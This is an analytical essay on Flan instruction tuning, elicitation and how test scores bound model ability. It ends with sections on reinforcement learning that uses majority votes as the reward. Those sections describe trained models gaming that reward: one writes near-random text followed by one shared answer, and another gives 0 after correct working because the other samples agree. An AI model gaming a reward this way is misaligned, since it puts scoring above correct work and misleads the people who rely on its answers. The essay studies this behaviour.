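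Some scores rose when part of the training data was left out. Finetuning on Flan 2021 alone beat the full collection on zero-shot BBH, 28.1 to 26.2. Removing few-shot templates from the full collection raised its BBH score slightly, to 27.6, and its zero-shot average on five reasoning tests from 35.8 to 38.9. The paper's claim that mixed prompts improve every setting is therefore too strong, though it holds for most settings.

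In the last column, removing the reasoning data lowers the score from 33.9 to 18.2, but this 15.7-point fall should not be treated as the separate contribution of reasoning data. Removing any of the other three parts lowers the score about as much, and Flan 2021, which had none of the new parts, scored 26.0, higher than the newer recipe with one part missing. Either the parts depend heavily on each other or this score is very sensitive to details such as the form of the answer. The five reasoning tests give cleaner evidence, because there the model without reasoning data still beat Flan 2021, by 28.8 to 24.6, and the full recipe reached 35.8.

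Balancing the sources also matters, but probably more for avoiding a bad mixture than for finding the ideal one. The unbalanced run lost 4.9 points on zero-shot MMLU. Compared with weighting every source equally, the team's chosen weights raised MMLU by only 0.8 points and lowered the reasoning score by 1.3.

### How many tasks are enough

Longpre and colleagues also finetuned five sizes of T5 on random subsets of 8 to about 1,800 tasks. Scores on held-in tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, less so for larger models. Every subset included the held-in tasks, so in a larger subset each of them made up a smaller share of the training, which probably explains the decline. Scores on the held-out MMLU kept rising, roughly as

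$$s(N) \approx a + b \log N$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks. Each doubling of the number of tasks then adds the same number of points, and 100 extra tasks are worth a lot at the start and very little at the end. This agrees with The Decoder's account of the Flan paper, in which models improved greatly with the first 282 tasks and only a little more with the full 1,836.

Counting tasks ignores that some are more useful than others. When the team dropped Super-Natural Instructions, which has about 1,550 tasks, the MMLU score fell by 0.5 points. Dropping the 62 tasks of Flan 2021 lowered it by 1.6 points, and dropping the part of P3 that Flan 2021 doesn't cover lowered it by 2.6. A random subset of Flan 2022 consists mostly of Super-Natural Instructions tasks, so the curve may be weak evidence of what a more varied set of 1,800 tasks could do. Longpre and colleagues warn against expecting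 gains from more tasks without attention to their diversity and quality.

These experiments also undermine Wei and colleagues' 2021 explanation for why finetuning made their models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks. They had suggested that about 40 training tasks used up all the models' capacity. But in the later study, only the smallest T5 did best with fewer than the full set of tasks. The second smallest, though far below 8 billion parameters, was still improving as tasks were added. Something else in the 2021 set-up must have caused the harm, perhaps the base model or the narrower choice of templates.

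### Flan-T5 against a model 58 times larger

In the study, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 XL outscored OPT-IML-Max, the finetuned version of Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT, by 52.4 to 47.1 on few-shot MMLU and by 39.3 to 35.7 on few-shot BBH. The two models were finetuned on similar collections, and Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94 percent of OPT-IML's tasks are also in Flan 2022.

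This doesn't show that Flan's methods can make up for a difference of 172 billion parameters, because the models were already very different before instruction tuning. Iyer and colleagues note that T5 was trained on a trillion tokens and OPT on only 180 billion. T5 also has a different architecture, with one part that reads the input and another that writes the output, and earlier work had found that such models gain more from finetuning than models of OPT's type at similar sizes. Separating the effect of the data from that of the model would require finetuning the same model on both collections, but Meta did not release its exact templates and mixture.

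Still, there are signs that the details of the recipe matter. Iyer and colleagues removed inverted templates because these made it hard to assign tasks to categories. They also tried few-shot training but dropped it because it lowered their average scores in most cases and the models often stopped producing answers in the required form. They suspected that the models had become too used to the fixed separator between examples, since changing it at test time greatly reduced the problem. Flan's templates vary the separators, the spacing and the position of the instruction, which could well be why few-shot training helped the Flan team and hurt Iyer and colleagues. Longpre and colleagues also consider templates and mixed prompts the most likely differences.

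The safest comparisons use the same base model. With T5 XL, Flan 2022 scored 50.3 on zero-shot MMLU, compared with 46.1 for P3, 41.4 for Flan 2021 and 35.6 for Super-Natural Instructions. Its 4.2-point lead over P3, the next best collection, is solid but much less remarkable than beating a model 58 times the size.

### Academic tasks and open-ended requests

Flan's tasks come mostly from datasets that researchers built because a program could score the answers, but people often want other things from a language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, found that about 18 percent of its customers' requests were for classification and question answering, while about 57 percent were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

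OpenAI made InstructGPT by first finetuning GPT-3 on example answers that people wrote. Raters then ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to produce answers that the second model scored highly. For comparison, OpenAI also finetuned GPT-3 on about a million Flan 2021 examples. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answer to the Flan version's 78 percent of the time.

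The comparison somewhat favours InstructGPT, because the test requests came from the same source as its training requests. It also predates Flan 2022. But the Flan version did worse even than a GPT-3 finetuned only on the human-written answers. Much of the gap therefore comes from differences in the training requests and answers, and would remain if OpenAI had never used human rankings.

Tay, who co-wrote the Flan paper, concedes part of this in the post *A New Open Source Flan 20B with UL2*, describing the data as "academic tasks for academic tasks", with typically short outputs. Tay adds that Flan still made models more useful for creative writing and explanations. According to The Decoder, human raters preferred Flan-PaLM to plain PaLM nearly 80 percent of the time on requests of this kind. That is a real improvement, but plain PaLM is a weak baseline because it sometimes repeats the question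 instead of answering it.

Longpre and colleagues reply that human feedback is "likely additive" to instruction tuning, so developers can use both. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, since the two methods have different weaknesses. Training on human preferences made InstructGPT worse at several academic tasks. Mixing in pretraining text reversed most of the decline, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. The OpenAI team wrote that the most broadly capable instruction-following model would combine both types of data. The objection seems right to me on the narrower question of whether Flan's data alone can produce a good general assistant.

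### Instruction data in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use other models to write most of the finetuning examples. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's paper on its model of the same name, lists 3.5 million solutions to programming problems with the reasoning written out, all from one of OpenAI's open models. It also lists about 370,000 records of a model working at a computer's command line, and search problems that need 50 to 100 searches each. The target in these records is a whole sequence of actions, whereas a Flan target was often a single word. Programs then filter the results, for instance by discarding records in which a model edits software without running the tests. After finetuning, developers train the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results that a program can check.

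Finetuning mixtures still include ordinary instructions. *Motif 3* (2026) combines data for instruction following, reasoning, coding and knowledge with complete records of tool use. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compared finetuning on such records alone with finetuning on a mixture, and found that the model needed the general instruction data to act well as an agent, particularly to follow precise constraints. Similarly, in the Flan ablations, variety in the training data helped on tasks outside it.

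Flan is now used at an earlier stage of training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of Flan among the sources for OLMo 2's mid-training, a stage between pretraining and finetuning that uses smaller amounts of better data. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers the next model in that series, tested a mid-training mixture with and without instructions and written-out reasoning. Including them raised the average score from 48.8 to 50.7 before any finetuning.

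Reusing Flan this way can contaminate evaluations, because Flan consists of benchmark data in templates and a model trained on it may later be tested on questions it has already seen. The Olmo team removed over 60,000 training examples of one reading test, DROP, from Flan and other sources, and the model's score on that test fell substantially. Some of that decline may reflect the loss of legitimate training on that kind of question. The team also found all of GSM8K in its data, but the model did better on GSM8K after they removed it, so contamination doesn't always raise scores.

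*FineInstructions* is probably the most ambitious successor to Flan's templates. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) criticise the older collections as narrow and unrealistic, although they use Flan as one of their 20 sources. They turned real user requests into about 18 million templates, then had models match the templates to web documents and fill in the gaps. At least 80 percent of each answer had to come directly from the document, which limits how many of a model's own mistakes enter the data. This produced over a billion instruction-answer pairs, enough to replace ordinary pretraining text. Models trained only on these pairs gave better answers than models trained on the same number of tokens from the original documents.

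## What the two results show about abilities already in a model

Two months after the Flan paper, a Google team combined the two methods on medical exams. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) tested the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM on three sets of multiple-choice questions. MedQA has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, MedMCQA has questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and PubMedQA asks about the abstracts of research papers. The vote was over 11 sampled solutions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

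| Test | PaLM, direct answer | Flan-PaLM, direct answer | Flan-PaLM, one reasoned answer | Flan-PaLM, vote of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.9 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 67.6 |
| MedMCQA | 54.5 | 56.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| PubMedQA | 55.0 | 79.0 | 77.2 | 75.2 |

The paper compares voting with direct answers, which mixes the effect of voting with the effect of writing out the reasoning. Compared with a single reasoned answer, voting scored 7.3 points higher on MedQA and 4.0 higher on MedMCQA, but 2.0 lower on PubMedQA. The team had not expected the lower score. Presumably PubMedQA has more questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong, and there was little room to improve anyway, since a single human rater scores 78.0 percent. The team also used voting on the medical subjects of MMLU, where Flan-PaLM scored 83.5 percent in professional medicine and 84.0 percent in clinical knowledge.

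Flan's finetuning helped most where voting didn't, adding 24 points on PubMedQA but only 1.4 on MedQA. Without it, the largest PaLM did slightly worse on PubMedQA than the 62-billion-parameter version, and much worse than an 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, which scored 67.6 percent. The form of the task probably caused the largest PaLM's low score, since it is unlikely to be worse at interpreting medical abstracts than a model about a seventieth of its size.

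Answers to patients' questions changed even more, and with less intervention. A panel of clinicians judged that 61.9 percent of Flan-PaLM's long answers agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.9 percent of answers by other clinicians. The team then kept Flan-PaLM's parameters fixed and used 40 example answers to train a short string of numbers that goes in front of every prompt. With this prefix, the model (now called Med-PaLM) also reached 92.9 percent. Forty examples can't contain much medicine, so nearly all of the knowledge must have been in Flan-PaLM already. But the share of answers with incorrect or inappropriate content rose slightly, from 16.1 to 18.7 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for clinicians.

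### A test score as a lower bound

Getting a model to show an ability that a simpler test misses is called elicitation. The reasoning behind it is short. Write $s(\theta, \pi)$ for the score of a model with parameters $\theta$ under a procedure $\pi$, which covers the prompt, the number of samples and the way of choosing among them. The best score that anyone could get from the model is

$$S(\theta) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} s(\theta, \pi)$$

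where $\Pi$ is the set of procedures that don't supply the answers from outside. No single test can exceed this maximum, except by luck or because the model has seen the questions before. So each test gives a lower bound on $S(\theta)$, and no test gives an upper bound. Someone who had tested Flan-PaLM on MedQA with direct answers would have been right to report 60.3 percent and wrong to conclude that the model couldn't do better. For the same reason, the lower PubMedQA score with voting doesn't show that the model lacks anything, because the 79.0 percent from direct answers still stands.

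Voting is clean evidence that the abilities were already in the model, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. The extra correct answers come from output probabilities the model already had.

Flan changes the parameters from $\theta$ to some $\theta'$, so a Flan-PaLM score is a lower bound for Flan-PaLM and strictly implies nothing about PaLM. The finetuning could have taught the model new abilities, since even 0.2 percent of PaLM's training computation is enough to process about 1.5 billion tokens of text. That small share of computation, together with better scores on kinds of task absent from the finetuning data, might suggest that PaLM already had the abilities, but doesn't establish it. Someone worried about what people might do with a published model can avoid the question by including finetuning that takes little computation among the procedures in $\Pi$, because it then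 doesn't matter whether the finetuning revealed an ability or taught it.

### Gains measured in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses compute-equivalent gain to compare improvements made to models after their initial training. If an improved model trained with an amount of computation $C$ performs as well as an unimproved model trained with $C'$, the gain is $C'/C$. For example, chain-of-thought prompting raised the GSM8K score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM by more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. The larger model took about nine times the computation to train, so the gain is about 9. Most of the improvements surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Any finetuning they needed typically took less than 1 percent as much computation as the original training.

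Their estimates for voting come from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google finetuned on scientific papers and tested with and without voting. They put the gain on MMLU's science and maths subjects at 5 for finetuning alone and 12 with voting. The estimates were 67 and 2,400 on problems from university courses, and 1,700 and 1,200,000 on competition maths.

Davidson and colleagues themselves find some of these figures implausibly high, and the arithmetic explains why. They assume that the score rises by a fixed number of points, $b$, each time training computation goes up tenfold. An improvement of $\Delta$ points then has a gain of

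$$10^{\Delta / b}$$

If ten times the training computation adds 15 points, a 15-point improvement has a gain of 10. If it adds only 2.5 points, the same improvement has a gain of a million. A huge gain may therefore only mean that larger models were barely better at that test. On GSM8K, voting raises the estimate only from 5 to 6, which seems too small a rise given that voting removed about two fifths of the original PaLM's errors. The chain-of-thought figure is probably too high, because Google trained the largest PaLM on too little data for its size, and Davidson and colleagues got smaller gains from newer models. The estimates are good enough to show that forecasts based on training computation alone will be too low, but not to show by how much.

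They also expect voting to be a one-time gain, because it is an obvious technique and there may not be a much better way to select an answer. This expectation has held up fairly well for methods that use only the model's own samples. Tools, better finetuning data and programs that run a model as an agent had much more room to improve.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that evaluators should use the best available methods when they test for dangerous abilities, and should treat the result as a lower bound because better methods may appear after release. They suggest a safety buffer, so that precautions begin before a model becomes dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 percent of attempts. Rules that apply only to very large training runs would miss most of these improvements, which are cheap enough for many people to make.

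The right testing procedure also depends on what an attacker could check. A vote helps someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, but someone trying to break into a computer knows at once whether an attempt worked and needs only one success. If a model succeeds in 2 percent of attempts, it has about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, although a vote would almost certainly pick a failure. Testing with one attempt per task, or even with self-consistency, would greatly underestimate that risk.

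### Practice at the form of the test

One model can also look more able than another on a benchmark mostly because it has had more practice. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models, which had only been pretrained. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The team then finetuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the difference shrank to half a point on both tests.

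They also recreated the gap by finetuning only some of the older models, which gave those models an advantage of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Finetuning all of the older models removed it. Another experiment used ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks on which newer models had no significant lead. These normally compare the probability a model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question. When the team listed the options and asked the model to choose, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large lead. The questions were the same both times, so the lead can't come from memorised answers; the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions.

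Flan includes many multiple-choice questions, so much of its effect on MMLU is probably of this kind, especially for T5, which started at the level of guessing. The gain still has some value, because a multiple-choice test can't measure the knowledge of a model that can't choose between listed options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice lifted smaller models above chance, so abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models turned out to grow more gradually with size. The maths result is harder to interpret, because 600,000 problems, about 200 million tokens, could well teach a model both some maths and the form of the test.

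### Does later training reveal ability or add it?

In the abstract for *Rethinking Pretraining*, a talk at the 2026 machine learning conference MLSys, the speaker takes one side of this dispute, arguing that nearly all advanced abilities ultimately come from the pretraining data, and that later training is still essential for controlling how a model behaves. The speaker bases this on their work on finetuning with very little data, which resembles the Med-PaLM result with 40 examples.

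The most thorough evidence for this side comes from reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems, which makes a model's successful solutions more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training by giving both many attempts per problem. A problem counts as solved if any of $k$ attempts is right, a measure called pass@k. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving the problem is

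$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of its attempts. After training, it solves one of them 60 percent of the time and never solves the other. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5 to 30 percent. With 100 attempts at each problem, however, the base model solves about 99 percent of such problems at least once, and the trained model solves 50 percent.

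Yue and colleagues found that in maths, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models were better on one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the score with 256 attempts fell steadily.

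With so many attempts, the base model could get some answers right by guessing. Yue and colleagues therefore read its reasoning on the GSM8K problems it solved at least once but in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. The overall result was the same for programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by chance. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked only two problems.

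All this suggests that the training mostly made existing solutions more frequent. But a solution can count as existing even if the model almost never produces it. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution, so pass@k measures how easily a model finds an answer, and the cut-off for calling this an ability is a choice. A solution that turns up once in 500 attempts is useful to almost no one without a reliable checker, and self-consistency can't find it. For users without a checker, training that makes such a solution the most likely one adds something useful, even if the model could already produce it occasionally.

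Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, does add solutions. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. They compare distillation to instruction tuning, since both train a model on answers it didn't write. Their conclusion about reinforcement learning therefore doesn't carry over to Flan, which could also add abilities. But Flan's target answers are often a single word, which gives a model less to learn from than long worked solutions.

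*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains beyond the base model's abilities. The method uses many attempts to find problems at the edge of what a model can solve, provides a teacher's guidance on problems near or past that edge, and then applies reinforcement learning. Base models from three families scored higher with both one attempt and 256. But the teacher supplied the new reasoning, so the result supports Yue and colleagues' account more than it contradicts it.

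Yue and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learning alone could do the same with far more training. Their maths experiments covered models of up to 32 billion parameters and training methods that were public in early 2025, which is a weak basis for conclusions about today's largest systems. They thought that longer training, better exploration and tasks with many steps of interaction might produce new abilities. For the models they tested, the evidence is stronger for the view that reinforcement learning reveals abilities already present, but it does not prove that this limit is general.

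### The majority answer as a reward

Wang and colleagues had suggested using self-consistency to produce training data, so that a model could learn to give the voted answer at the first attempt. Reinforcement learning allows a developer to repeat this continuously. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced, the model samples 64 solutions to a question without a known answer. A program takes the most common answer, $\hat{a}$, and gives each sample the reward

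$$r_i = \mathbb{1}(a_i = \hat{a})$$

Training then makes the rewarded samples more likely, and the next vote uses the updated model. Zuo and colleagues trained directly on each benchmark's questions, without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1 to 54.9 percent, although its score on GPQA's science questions fell slightly.

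On one set of competition problems, a smaller model's final accuracy was more than 20 points above that of its own starting vote. It could not have achieved this by only learning to reproduce its original votes. As single answers improve, the votes improve too, and so do the rewards.

The method works even when many votes are wrong, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to what they call lucky hits. Suppose the right answer is 12, but 10 of 64 samples give 7, 3 give 12, and the other 51 are scattered among other wrong answers. The program treats 7 as correct, but it still rightly gives the 51 scattered samples a reward of 0, so about 80 percent of the rewards are right. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37 percent of the majority answers were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were. The second figure makes the method look better than it is. In the example, every sample that earns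 a positive reward is wrong, so training discourages many wrong answers but encourages one of them.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not the answer is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for a family of rewards that a model computes from its own outputs. All of these rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences. In the paper's experiments, accuracy rose and then fell with every such method, and the timing depended mainly on the starting model.

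Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied one of these collapses in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority answers and, for comparison, on the true ones. On two sets of maths problems, both kinds of training reached about the same peak accuracy. On a larger and harder set, accuracy with majority answers peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then dropped, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earned full reward because identical answers always agree.

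According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), a model can come to give the same answer to every question because training on one problem changes its answers to others, and small shifts in the same direction add up. A wrong majority on one question can't explain this collapse by itself. The collapse gets worse as the training set grows. This fits He and colleagues' finding that small sets of problems are safe, even when all the initial majority answers are wrong, and it may explain why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small benchmarks, mostly saw improvement.

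Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early and using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. In work by He and colleagues, rewards based on checking a solution, which is often easier than finding one, had more lasting success. Both remedies add information that the vote doesn't contain. There is also some doubt about how much of the early improvement comes from the votes, since *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites studies in which models improved with spurious rewards or because they had already seen the test questions. If a meaningless reward can raise a score, the training is probably bringing out something the model could already do.

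The opposite can happen too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model after 846 steps of training on majority answers to science questions. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water for a certain concentration, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but then answered 0. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both solutions earned the full reward because all the other samples had also ended in 0. A benchmark that checks only final answers would have marked both wrong.
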